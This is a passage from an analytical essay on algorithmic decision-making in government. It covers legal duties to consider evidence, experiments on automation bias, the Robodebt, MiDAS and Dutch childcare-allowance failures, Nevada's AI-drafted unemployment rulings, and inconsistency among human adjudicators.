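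The US Secretary of Agriculture set maximum rates that market agencies could charge for buying and selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards, which led to a long legal dispute. According to Quimbee's *Morgan v. United States*, a summary of the first Supreme Court case, the challengers alleged that the Secretary had not personally considered the evidence, the oral arguments or the briefs. In 1936 the Court held that "the one who decides must hear", although assistants could sift and analyse the evidence first. The allegation therefore had to go to trial.

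The Secretary testified that the order represented his own reactions to findings his department's officials had prepared. In 1938 the U.S. Supreme Court voided the order because he had not given the agencies the "full hearing" that the statute required. They first saw the department's proposed findings when they received the final order, so they had no chance to answer them. A trader who first sees a program's draft findings in the signed order could make the same complaint.

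The Secretary then made a new order, and the challengers questioned him again about how he had reached his conclusions, how much of the record he had studied and what he had discussed with his subordinates. In 1941 the U.S. Supreme Court held that the trial court should not have allowed this questioning. Justice Frankfurter compared the Secretary to a judge, whom nobody may cross-examine about how he reached a judgment. American officials must therefore consider the evidence, but the people they rule against can rarely ask them whether they did. Later cases allow such questions if the challengers make a strong showing of bad faith, or if the official left no findings to review.

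This restriction has good reasons behind it, since officials would get little done if every losing party could question them under oath, and their answers would often be self-serving. But it protects an official's thoughts, and a computer system also keeps records of what the official did. A log can show that an officer opened a 300-page file at 11:02 and signed the order at 11:04. A saved draft can show that the officer changed only the date. Neither record proves that the officer failed to think, since the officer might have read the file on paper the day before, but it would be reasonable to ask for an explanation.

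Canadian lawyers have started to look for this kind of evidence. Daily Hive quotes the immigration lawyer Mario Bellissimo on a case in which the reasons for refusal had the same timestamp as the processing of the application. The department replied that its tools do not refuse applications or recommend refusal. Falco (2025), in *Decisions made by AI*, suggests that a tribunal's duty to produce its record might extend to the information it gave an AI program, but admits that the argument has not yet succeeded. The Federal Court of Canada considered the Chinook software again in *Mehrara*, a 2024 challenge to refused study-permit and visa applications. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* says applicants were entitled to know "not much at all" about the software.

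Delegation is therefore easiest to prove when the software makes a blatant mistake. If the program in the Osman case had cited four real cases, the arbitrator could have delegated just as much and the award would almost certainly have stood.

### Do people correct bad advice?

Courts seldom find out what an officer did with a recommendation, so experiments are the best evidence of what officers are likely to do. Automation bias means following a machine's recommendation without enough checking, but researchers measure it in different ways.

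Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc compared machine advice with human advice in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted. Some learned that it came from an algorithm, others from a human expert. In the first experiment, with 605 participants, people were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second, with 904, gave the same result. It also found that participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The researchers call this selective adherence.

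In the third experiment, 1,345 civil servants again showed no special deference to the algorithm, and they showed no selective adherence either. The researchers suspected that officials had become more alert to discrimination after a recent scandal in which Dutch authorities used an algorithm in wrongly accusing parents of childcare-benefit fraud. If so, the improvement might fade as people forget the scandal. The results also do not show that officials are good at rejecting bad advice, because someone who trusts algorithms and experts equally can trust both too much.

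A European Commission study tested whether professionals would correct a biased program. In it, 1,411 human-resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a discriminatory program or one designed to be fair. They followed the advice in 55% of cases, whichever program gave it. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone was not enough to prevent discrimination. The fair program reduced gender bias but not bias over nationality. Participants also tended to accept advice that suited their preferences, especially when it favoured people like themselves.

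These professionals rejected almost half of the advice, so they were not rubber-stamping it, but their rejections did not depend on whether the program was biased. Suppose a program makes 200 yes-or-no recommendations, 20 of them wrong, and an officer rejects 45% of them regardless of whether they are right. The officer will correct nine of the 20 errors but reverse 81 of the 180 correct recommendations, so the number of wrong decisions will rise from 20 to 92. A regulator that cites a high rate of disagreement as proof of careful review may have this problem without knowing it.

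*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) measured how often people abandon their own answer for a wrong one. Participants identified something, saw a recommendation and could then change their answer. Members of the public switched to incorrect advice in 143 of 1,592 trials (9.0%), and cadets at West Point, the US military academy, did so in 3.9%. These rates are fairly low, perhaps partly because everyone had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice. An officer who opens a file with the risk score at the top does not have that protection. The experiment did not measure how often people miss something because a program's output omits it, which is the danger when a program summarises a trader's reply.

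The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from AI. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. In most offices, an officer can accept a draft with one click but must write a new order to reject it.

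People seem less prone to automation bias when they have expertise and a real stake in the task. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and knew little about the task, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks that matched their work. Where experts doing realistic work did show the bias, the evidence was much weaker. This gives some reason to expect less automation bias from a trained adjudicating officer than from an online worker. But officers can also be in a hurry, like the Delhi tax commissioner who blamed his workload for six unchecked citations.

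### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher on technology policy, thinks governments rely far too much on human sign-off. In a 2022 article he reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some barred decisions made solely by software, some stressed that officials could depart from its advice, and others required "meaningful" human involvement. He concluded from the experimental evidence that people are mostly unable to do what these policies require of them. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) summarises Green as arguing that such policies work as rubber stamps in practice. It also cites a 1983 explanation by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued that automation leaves people with monitoring, the job they do worst.

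Green's more original claim is that the policies do harm. An agency that could not defend a flawed program on its merits can defend it by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, that official takes the blame, though they did not choose the program and may have had no practical way to detect the error. The agency and its supplier avoid having to show that the program was fit for use.

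In *Haghshenas*, Brown treated the software as legally irrelevant once he found that an officer had made the decision, although nobody had explained to him what the software did. Rules that apply only to "solely" automated decisions also create an incentive to add a human signature, because it may take the decision outside those rules. The French law on algorithms and the EU court's *SCHUFA* ruling reduce that incentive because they can apply even when a person acts on the software's output.

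Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that people can oversee it in the way the agency proposes. The public or its representatives could review that justification before the agency adopted the program. Green does not want to remove the officials and leave the software in charge.

One objection is that Green asks more of assisted officers than of unassisted ones, whose accuracy agencies also seldom test. Another is that the experiments on experts are less discouraging than those on online workers. An official can also do things that accuracy figures don't measure, such as listening to a trader whose circumstances no designer foresaw. These are good reasons to keep a person involved, but they don't answer Green's complaint about agencies that treat the person's presence as proof of a safe system. An agency that claims its officers will catch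 the program's mistakes can test that claim by giving them files with known errors.

### Conditions for real review

An officer first needs the power to disagree with the system. TechDispatch (2025), a publication of the European Data Protection Supervisor, lists mistaken assumptions, including that human operators have the authority to decide and suitable means of overriding the system. An officer may have full authority under the statute and still need a supervisor's permission to depart from a score. If agreeing with the score needs no permission, this requirement steers the officer towards agreeing.

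Officers also need time, and evidence that does not come from the program. An officer who sees only a score of 0.75 can accept or distrust it but cannot correct it. With the trading records and the trader's full reply, the officer can check whether the alleged contact with an insider took place. Training helps if it teaches officers where a particular program fails, because a general warning that AI can make mistakes does not help them identify which recommendations are wrong.

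*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends several ways to make review more than a formality. Officials should form their own judgment before they see the recommendation, and give reasons for agreeing with it as well as for disagreeing. The program could show a range instead of a single figure. Managers should keep workloads low enough that officials have time to think, and audit a sample of the cases in which the official agreed. These audits matter because an official who wrongly accepts a recommendation leaves no visible conflict for a manager to investigate.

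*Cybernetic and Epistemic* cites a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which found that people relied less on AI when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. However, participants preferred and trusted the designs that did not require this. An agency that chooses software based on what its staff prefer may therefore pick the version that makes them less careful.

Requiring a SEBI officer to read the file and reach a provisional view before opening the program's draft also takes time. The program can still save typing and catch things the officer overlooked, but it can't save most of the reading. Nevada's plan for five-minute unemployment rulings depends on the referee not doing this first.

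## Do appeals correct errors that algorithms make in bulk?

When an officer misjudges a case, a successful appeal usually repairs most of the damage. Software that applies a faulty rule repeats the error in every case the rule covers, so a successful appeal cancels one order while the program keeps producing others like it. Appeals can stop these orders only if enough people appeal and the agency changes the rule when it loses.

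Welfare agencies in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands have all made errors in bulk. People could appeal in all three places, but the errors still went on for years.

### How Robodebt invented debts

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, nicknamed Robodebt, to look for people it had overpaid in benefits. A person's benefit for each fortnight depended on their earnings in that fortnight, which they reported at the time. Because the tax office's records gave only totals for longer periods, the system divided a person's pay for the year equally among the 26 fortnights, then looked for fortnights in which this average was higher than the income the person had reported, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report on six people involved in the scheme.

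Take a student who earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops work, claims benefit and truthfully reports no income. Suppose the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. (The real rules were more complicated.)

| | True earnings | Averaged earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight at work | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |
| Income in each fortnight on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 |
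| Benefit due per fortnight | A$600 | A$200 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$7,800 | A$2,600 |

On the averaged figures, the department has overpaid the student by A$5,200. In fact she received exactly what she was due.

Averaging can also fail for people who stay on benefit all year. Under the same rules, someone who earns A$2,000 in one fortnight and nothing in the next should get no benefit and then A$600. Averaging gives them A$200 a fortnight, or A$400 in total, which creates a false debt of A$200 every four weeks. The method is reliable only when earnings are steady. Peter Whiteford, a professor who analysed the department's data, found that almost nobody with earnings had a completely stable income, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*. Whiteford wrote in Austaxpolicy that the assumption of steady earnings was particularly unlikely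 to hold for students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

When the figures differed, the system automatically sent a letter asking the person to confirm or update their income. Anyone who did not reply, or could not explain the difference with documents such as payslips and bank statements, received a demand calculated from the average. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), Justice Murphy wrote that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

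The error rate depends on what counts as an error. Legally, it was 100%, because the government eventually admitted that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without other evidence that the person's income was steady. Nobody knows how many of these people had received the right benefit all along, and the government argued in court that some of them did owe money.

### Tribunal rulings that did not stop the scheme

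People who received a demand could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could decide the case afresh. By the end of May 2017, the tribunal had rejected averaging in about 29 decisions, according to Murphy. Five of the most detailed came from tribunal member Terry Carney, a law professor, who issued the first of them on 8 March 2017. In the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a minister in a later government cited a higher count of 424 tribunal cases, presumably because it covered a longer period.

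The Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, neither appealed against Carney's rulings nor followed them in other cases. An appeal would have gone to the tribunal's second tier, where the rulings would have become public. Without one, nobody outside each case saw the ruling, so later claimants could not cite it. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the later public inquiry's finding that silence protected the government from bad publicity.

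Even inside the department, the rulings did not reach everyone who needed them. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the manager of the department's appeals branch testified that she had not read a key decision. She said that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions per person a year, although most of the staff presumably had other work. The public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), recommended a system for identifying tribunal cases that raise significant legal questions and sending them to senior officials.

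The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, also had a chance to stop the scheme, but he concluded in April 2017 that it complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior official, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled him. Her department's lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the legislation. Officials were under pressure to find savings, and the government expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

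Court action ended the scheme. In September 2019, the government's Solicitor-General advised that parts of the averaging process were unlawful. In November, in the test case *Amato*, the government agreed to a court declaration that one woman's debt was invalid.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency accused people of fraud using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), software launched in 2013 that compared claimants' statements with employers' records. In a federal lawsuit, claimants alleged that MiDAS spread a worker's pay for a quarter over all the weeks in that quarter, the same mistake as in Robodebt but over a shorter period. They also alleged that it sent questionnaires to online accounts that people no longer checked, and treated a failure to respond as grounds for a fraud finding. The penalty for fraud could be four times the overpayment.

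WCMU's *State Supreme Court to hear case involving thousands of Michigan residents* (2018) reports that the program falsely accused as many as 40,000 people, and that an internal review found 93% of its accusations to be wrong. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency was reviewing about 28,000 fraud cases from 2013 to 2015, and had reversed 47.5% of those it had reviewed in 2017.

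The two figures probably cover different cases, those that the program decided alone and those in which staff also played some part. If so, the findings that involved staff were more reliable, but still only about half of them were correct. A reversal does not prove that the agency had paid the right amount, because people can receive too much through an honest mistake.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped deciding fraud cases automatically in August 2015. Its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) announced a settlement that formalized the reforms. It is unclear why the practice lasted so long. Gongwer, a Michigan political news service, noted that the state had never really explained whether the program malfunctioned or people had given it the wrong settings. Appeals probably gave little warning of the errors,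 since someone who never saw the questionnaire could easily miss the fraud notice and the appeal deadline.

### When the highest court upheld the strict line

Dutch parents took disputes over childcare allowance to the highest administrative court, which for years sided with the tax administration. The state paid the allowance in advance, and parents had to cover part of the cost of childcare themselves. From 2013, the tax administration used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, and its staff checked those with the highest scores. The data-protection authority later found that the administration had used applicants' nationality in an unlawful and discriminatory way. Investigators also stopped payments to whole groups of parents who used the same childminding agency.

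Parents who could not prove that they had paid their full share had to repay the entire allowance for the year. Suppose a family received €9,000 and had to contribute €1,000, but could prove only €600 of that. The tax administration would demand back the full €9,000 because of the unproven €400. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros.

The Raad van State upheld this all-or-nothing reading of the law, and district courts largely followed. In October 2019 the Raad van State abandoned the reading and held that the tax administration could consider what parents had paid and how much hardship repayment would cause them. In 2021 it acknowledged in a review of its own case law that it had kept to the earlier reading for too long. The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

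There is no Dutch error rate to compare with Michigan's 93%. Many of the demands were legally correct while the court accepted the strict reading, and became wrong when it changed its interpretation.

In 2017, while it was still upholding the strict line on repayment, the Raad van State required the government to publish the assumptions behind its nitrogen software. Similar openness about the risk model might have shown parents why the tax administration had picked them, but it would not have reduced what they had to repay.

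### Errors of the program and errors of law

Calling all three cases algorithm failures hides how different they were:

| System | What the software did | Main error |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Averaged income and issued demands | A rule that the law did not allow |
| MiDAS | Compared records and made fraud findings | Unclear: a malfunction or wrong settings |
| Dutch childcare allowance | Selected parents for checks | Use of nationality in selection, and a harsh reading of the law on repayment |

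Robodebt's arithmetic was sound, and a clerk with a calculator would have reached the same figures. The fault lay in the instruction to divide. In the Netherlands, a perfectly accurate model would have found every family with a €400 gap and exposed each of them to a €9,000 demand. The repayment rule determined how much families suffered, although the use of nationality helped to determine which families were affected.

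If a program has the wrong figure for one person's wages, the claimant can produce payslips and the tribunal can correct the figure, but the ruling will not help anybody else. A ruling that the method is unlawful applies, in principle, to everyone whose debt was calculated with it. Robodebt should therefore have been the easiest of the three for a tribunal to stop, because a single well-reasoned decision ought to have been enough.

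### Why so few wrong decisions are put right

Even 424 tribunal cases amount to only about one for every thousand people with an unlawful debt. Some others probably settled with the department or lost, but most never reached a tribunal. Sheehy and Ng point out in *The Challenges of AI Decision-Making in Government and Administrative Law* that people did not know a computer had produced their debt, and assumed that staff had calculated and checked it. Someone who trusts the calculation has no reason to appeal. Someone who distrusts it may still pay a small debt because fighting it would cost more.

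All three systems also shifted the burden of proof to the claimant, when an authority claiming money would normally have to show that the person owes it. Robodebt claimants had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips that were several years old and came from employers who were hard to trace. Michigan's claimants had to answer a questionnaire they might never have seen, and Dutch parents had to document every payment. In each case, missing paperwork counted against the claimant, so mistakes did the most harm to people with irregular jobs or disorganised lives.

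A late appeal raises a further dispute before anyone looks at the facts. In *Scott v Department of Labor and Economic Opportunity/Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2023), a Michigan Court of Appeals case, the agency had ordered Lillian Scott to pay restitution and penalties for fraud. She argued that the agency's notices had not told her enough, and that she therefore had good cause to appeal late. One judge dissented and would have upheld the rulings against her on both points. Before the 2023 decision, her case had already been to the state's Supreme Court and back.

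An agency that faces the same legal question in thousands of cases can choose which ones to take to court. A claimant who wins at a tribunal has no reason to appeal, so only the agency can take the question to a court that could settle it. The Australian department accepted each tribunal loss, which meant giving up a few debts but let it keep using its method. Settling early when a claimant has a strong case has a similar effect, because the claimant gets the money and the legal question stays unresolved.

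The tribunal's rulings did not bind the department in other people's cases. Making them binding would have carried a risk, because precedent spreads a senior court's mistakes as well as its correct rulings. In the Netherlands, lower courts followed the highest court when it was wrong, so its mistake reached families whose own judges might have been more lenient.

### Nevada's machine-drafted appeal rulings

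Nevada plans to have a Google system draft rulings in unemployment appeals, where a claimant should be able to expose an earlier mistake. According to Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*, the system bases its drafts partly on a database of Nevada unemployment law and past appeals. If a referee disagrees with a draft and revises it, the agency investigates the discrepancy. Those investigations could reveal a recurring fault, but they also give a busy referee a reason to accept the draft.

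The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* puts the total price of the AI tool at $2.6 million. When the state agency tried the tool on old appeals, it sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and did not gather information from all the documents. Its director, Christopher Sewell, said his staff had fixed both problems. The contract requires the tool's decisions to be correct nine times out of ten, as judged by state workers.

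A tool that only just met that standard would give referees 100 wrong drafts in every 1,000 appeals. That number is hard to judge without knowing how often referees make mistakes unaided. The pattern of errors matters too. If ten referees each misunderstand a different rule, their mistakes will be scattered and colleagues may notice them. But if the model misreads the rule on when someone has good cause to quit a job, the same mistake could appear in the draft for every claimant who quit.

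Elizabeth Carmona, a lawyer at Nevada Legal Services, warned in comments to Gizmodo that a court might be unable to undo the tool's factual mistakes. That seems partly overstated, because courts that defer on facts still usually require some evidence for them. A statement that no witness made should therefore fail once the claimant checks the transcript. A plausible misjudgment is more dangerous. If the draft accepts the employer's account of why the claimant left, and some evidence supports it, the court will probably defer, although the referee may have done little more than read the draft. The referee does hold the hearing, however, and so can compare the draft with what the witnesses said.

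An agency spokesperson told The Nevada Independent that human review could add 10 to 30 minutes to the tool's five. Referees working without the tool take from ten minutes to several hours, so a simple case might take longer with it. Most of the promised time savings would have to come from complicated appeals, where careful review matters most and a referee would spend half an hour on work that used to take several hours.

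There is little evidence yet on how the system performs. The Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation claimed in an award entry, *Transforming Public Service* (2025), that it had cut decision times by up to 75% and significantly improved consistency. But in 2026 The Nevada Independent still described the system as launching "in the coming weeks", so those results can hardly have come from ordinary use. *Wrong answers, faster*, a critical opinion column in the same outlet, has since described the system as rolled out. Claimants cannot opt out, and according to the column it is unclear whether the agency will tell them that software drafted their ruling.

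### Remedies that reach the whole system

A class action combines many claims that are too small to bring separately, and it can help people who never appealed. The firm behind the Robodebt case worked no-win, no-fee, and Murphy doubted that anyone could have brought the case otherwise. In 2021 the Federal Court of Australia approved a settlement of A$112 million, including legal costs, on top of the refunds the government had already promised. The court also declared that debts based solely on averaging were invalid for the whole group, which no tribunal ruling had done.

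The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) dealt with a claim that MiDAS had violated people's right to due process. The ACLU of Michigan's *State Constitutional Violations by Unemployment Agency* explains that the ruling lets most people sue the state for money when a state officer violates their rights under the state constitution. Legislators then set aside $20 million, according to SBAM's *$20M Set Aside To Settle Unemployment False Fraud Suit* (2022). Shared equally among 40,000 people, that would be $500 each before legal fees.

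Class actions work best when one question decides every claim, as the legality of averaging did. They would be much less useful against a language model that misjudged the evidence differently in each ruling.

An ombudsman can investigate without waiting for a lawsuit, but depends on honest answers from officials and usually cannot order a remedy. The Dutch National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families in 2017, two years before the Raad van State changed its position. In Australia, where officials had misled the Ombudsman, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended legally requiring officials to assist the Ombudsman and strengthening its power to obtain information.

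Unlike appeals, audits also cover decisions that nobody contests. The Michigan agency learned how often MiDAS was wrong by reviewing old cases, and a much smaller check could have revealed the problem. If 10% of decisions are wrong, a random sample of 200 should contain about 20 errors. Even if only 2% are wrong, the chance that the sample contains none is below 2%. But auditors have to test the rule as well as its application, because anyone who checked Robodebt's demands only against the department's own instructions would have passed them.

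The Royal Commission recommended that a public body monitor and audit automated decisions, and that agencies disclose their business rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. Sheehy and Ng also want a monitoring body. They would let software approve claims but send every refusal to a human, and would give refused claimants an advocate by default. Claimants would then no longer have to recognise mistakes alone, although Michigan's figures suggest that human review may still miss many of them. The Australian Government accepted 56 of the Royal Commission's recommendations, at least in principle. In March 2026 Chaney, a member of parliament, was still calling for a law to govern automated decisions (*NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*, 2026).

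Public inquiries can reveal what officials knew, which an appeal against a single debt rarely does. In 2021 Justice Murphy saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known Robodebt was unlawful, and thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. The documents supported a new claim that officials had knowingly or recklessly abused their powers. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the Federal Court of Australia approved up to A$475 million in further compensation, and Justice Beach considered the case against the officials stronger for the period from 2017. About 125,000 people have registered for a share, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), which puts the scheme's total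 cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

However, inquiries are slow. The Royal Commission began almost three years after Robodebt ended, following a change of government. The last compensation payments are due in July 2028. The Dutch parliament's inquiry reported in December 2020, more than a year after the Raad van State abandoned the strict line, and the Dutch government resigned the following month.

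A cheaper safeguard would be to require an agency to either change its method or appeal whenever a tribunal rejects the method on a point of law. Murphy thought that either course would have avoided much of the hardship caused by Robodebt. The Royal Commission wanted significant first-instance rulings on social security to be published so that other claimants could use them. The tribunal that took over in 2024 has a panel whose guidance decisions other members must take into account. Neither measure forces a department to apply a ruling to people who have not appealed. Robodebt continued for two years and eight months after Carney first held it unlawful.

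## Can algorithmic decisions be fairer and more accepted than human ones?

The failures in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands show the harm bad automation can do, but they are not evidence that officials decide well without it. Supporters of algorithms complain that critics compare software with an ideal adjudicator who reads every page and treats similar cases the same way. Real adjudicators disagree widely, get tired and fall behind.

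### How much human adjudicators differ

In the United States, people denied disability benefits can appeal to an administrative law judge, who works for the Social Security Administration but decides independently. SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Administrative Law Judges with the Highest and Lowest Allowance Rates* (2025) covers 1,062 judges who each closed more than 200 cases in the 2023 financial year. On average they allowed 57% of claims, but individual rates ranged from 6% to 95%. In one office, one judge allowed 91% of claims and another allowed 21%. At those rates, if both had decided the same 100 claims, they would have disagreed on at least 70.

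The judges decided different files, so some of the gap may come from differences between the claimants. GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2017), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, used a statistical model to allow for the claimant's age and impairment, the hearing office and other factors. It still estimated that a typical claim's chance of success could vary by as much as 46 percentage points depending on the judge.

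Immigration judges differ even more. TRAC is a research project that publishes individual judges' records. Its *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* (2024) explains why comparisons within a single court are the most revealing. If the court assigns cases at random, each judge who hears enough of them should get a similar mix of strong and weak claims, so large gaps must have some other cause, such as the judges' own views. The American asylum figures below come from TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), and the Canadian ones from Rehaag's *2024 Refugee Claim Data and IRB Member Recognition Rates* (2025).

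| Decision-makers | Share allowed by a strict one | Share allowed by a generous one |
|---|---|---|
| US disability judges, 2023 | 6% | 95% |
| San Francisco immigration judges, six years to August 2025 | 4.8% | 97.1% |
| New York immigration judges, six years to August 2025 | 2.6% | 92.4% |
| Canadian refugee board members, 2024 | 3.3% | 100% |
| Canadian refugee appeal members, 2024 | 4.8% | 69.1% |

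Some Canadian members specialise in particular regions or approve strong claims on paper, which explains part of the spread in acceptance rates. But the member who accepted 3.3% of claims would have accepted about 70% at the average rates for the claimants' countries. Many claimants win on appeal (30.6% of their appeals succeeded in 2024), but appeal members also differ widely in their decisions, so the outcome again depends partly on who decides the case.

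The evidence on tiredness is shakier. In 2011 Shai Danziger and colleagues reported that Israeli judges granted about 65% of parole requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end. The rate returned to about 65% after a food break. Critics pointed out that the order of the cases was not random and that prisoners without lawyers tended to come last. Fatigue may therefore explain much less of the drop than the original figures suggest.

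Delay does harm even when the eventual decision is right. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) describes American unemployment offices that received up to 33 times their normal number of claims during the pandemic. For much of 2020, more than a third of applicants waited over a month for benefits. Slow work is not necessarily careful, either. In nearly half of all refusals of food assistance in 2023, officials acted improperly or gave inadequate notice.

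### Coglianese's argument from existing law

Cary Coglianese, an American professor of administrative law, has argued for almost a decade that agencies can lawfully use machine learning. In *Regulating by Robot*, Coglianese and Lehr (2017) concluded that agencies could do so while complying with the rules on delegation, due process, equal protection and reason-giving. In *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, Coglianese and Lai (2022) added that government already runs on the algorithms of the human brain and of collective procedures, which suffer from poor memory, fatigue and bias and are far from transparent. For each task, they would ask whether software works better than the present process, rather than whether it is perfect.

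In this argument, a program is like a measuring instrument. An inspector who fines a company for storing food at too high a temperature has to show that the thermometer is accurate, but doesn't have to explain its physics. Similarly, an agency would have to state what its program is for, describe in general terms how it works, and show by testing that it does the job at least as well as officials do. Coglianese goes further in *AI, Taxi Drivers, and Administrative Law*, claiming that an agency that deliberately refused to use a tool proven to be better would almost certainly be acting arbitrarily.

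Ho and colleagues reach a related conclusion from constitutional law. American courts judge a procedure's fairness partly by the risk that it will wrongly deprive someone of a benefit, and an agency cannot know whether an official or a program poses the greater risk unless it tests both. Caputo (2026) would have courts reward such testing by deferring to agencies that evaluate their AI tools in a way that others can audit.

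In an earlier lecture, *Information Law and Automated Governance*, the British judge Lord Sales (2023) adds that a well-built system can leave a good audit trail and apply a rule consistently across more cases than any official could remember. An auditor can also test a program in a way that nobody can test a judge, by submitting the same file twice with only the claimant's nationality changed and seeing whether the answer changes.

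The thermometer comparison is imperfect, though, because a score for "insider trading" does not measure any single fact that must be proved in law, as the breakdown of the 0.75 score showed. The temperature of food is such a fact, so an accurate reading proves the breach. Testing can justify an agency's decision to buy a program without showing why a particular trader's explanation failed. American law may tolerate this more readily than Indian or Canadian law, under which decision-makers are expected to address a party's main arguments.

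### Has software improved the orders?

Governments are adopting AI without waiting for proof that it improves their decisions. *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process* (Ferrari Zumbini, 2026) cites a 2025 Italian law that requires public authorities to use AI to increase efficiency. Agencies have published many claims about speed but far less evidence that software makes their orders more accurate or consistent. One American state said that its system had taught itself all the eligibility rules and cleared a massive backlog in a month, but clearing a backlog does not show how many of the decisions were right.

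Ho and colleagues showed that outsiders can easily check such claims, at least those about the simpler task of answering the public's questions. They asked chatbots in 25 states three questions about unemployment benefits. Only 14 gave useful help on how to file a claim, eight on which documents to bring, and six on whether someone who quit because of ill health could qualify. Georgia had claimed that its chatbot identified requests accurately 99% of the time, but the chatbot could not answer the question about documents.

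Five states appeared to use generative AI, and their chatbots did much better on these questions. On a harder set of 11, the chatbots in Indiana and Mississippi each got ten right, while South Dakota's got three. Florida's stated the earnings rule correctly but miscalculated, saying that $7,000 was less than one and a half times $3,000. These tools date from mid-2025, and newer models would probably avoid that mistake. The differences between states are more informative, because they mean an agency can learn little about its own software from another agency's good results.

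According to Bell (2021), the Social Security Administration has tried using software to group similar disability claims so that one judge could decide them together. This should make the judge more consistent within the group, but if that judge allows only 6% of claims, everyone in the group faces the same low odds. The agency also has a program called Insight, which flags possible defects in draft decisions, such as a reference to a regulation that does not exist. This use of software is more modest and easier to defend, because the judge can check each flag against the draft.

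The best-documented gain in consistency owed little to algorithms. GAO found that the gap between strict and generous disability judges narrowed by five percentage points from 2007 to 2015, which officials credited to better quality reviews and training. The reforms also seem to have made approval less likely. NBER's *Appellate Judges and the Declining Rate of SSDI Approvals* reports that the approval rate on appeal fell by more than 20 points between 2008 and 2014, partly because of a training initiative for judges. Some claimants who lost in 2014 would therefore have won in 2008, and the narrower gap doesn't show which result was correct.

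### Consistency without a right answer

An agency can make its decisions consistent by making them uniformly harsh. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) reports that immigration judges denied 94% of asylum cases in June 2026. Among 130 judges who had served throughout the previous six years, three-quarters had raised their denial rates, by an average of 33 percentage points. The government had also dismissed many judges. Cottrell's *How firing 57% of the bench remade SF's immigration court* (2025) reports that 11 of the 12 judges fired in San Francisco in 2025 had granted relief in more than 90% of cases. That court has since closed, according to Rodriguez's *San Francisco immigration court shuts down after purge of judges* (2026). Dismissing the judges with the highest grant rates makes the remaining judges' decisions look more alike, whether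 or not the dismissed judges had decided wrongly.

The same thing can happen when an agency tests a program against past decisions. If the two disability judges who allowed 91% and 21% of claims had decided equal numbers of files that were identical in the data the program uses, a program that allows every claim would match 56% of their decisions. If the agency dropped the stricter judge's decisions from the test, the program's measured accuracy would rise to 91%. If it instead dropped the generous judge's decisions and had the program refuse every claim, measured accuracy would be 79%. In both cases, measured accuracy would rise even though the agency had learned nothing more about which claimants were disabled.

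The disability agency's own checks illustrate how hard it is to find an independent answer. Its Appeals Council reviewed decisions by the 12 most generous and 12 strictest judges, and agreed with most of these judges more than 70% of the time. To agree, the council had to find only that substantial evidence supported the decision and that the judge had made no legal error or abuse of discretion serious enough to justify changing it or sending it back. Under that standard, two judges could reach opposite results on the same file and both pass. The inspectors concluded that an extreme allowance rate does not by itself indicate wrong decisions, but a critic could just as fairly conclude that the review is too lenient to detect them.

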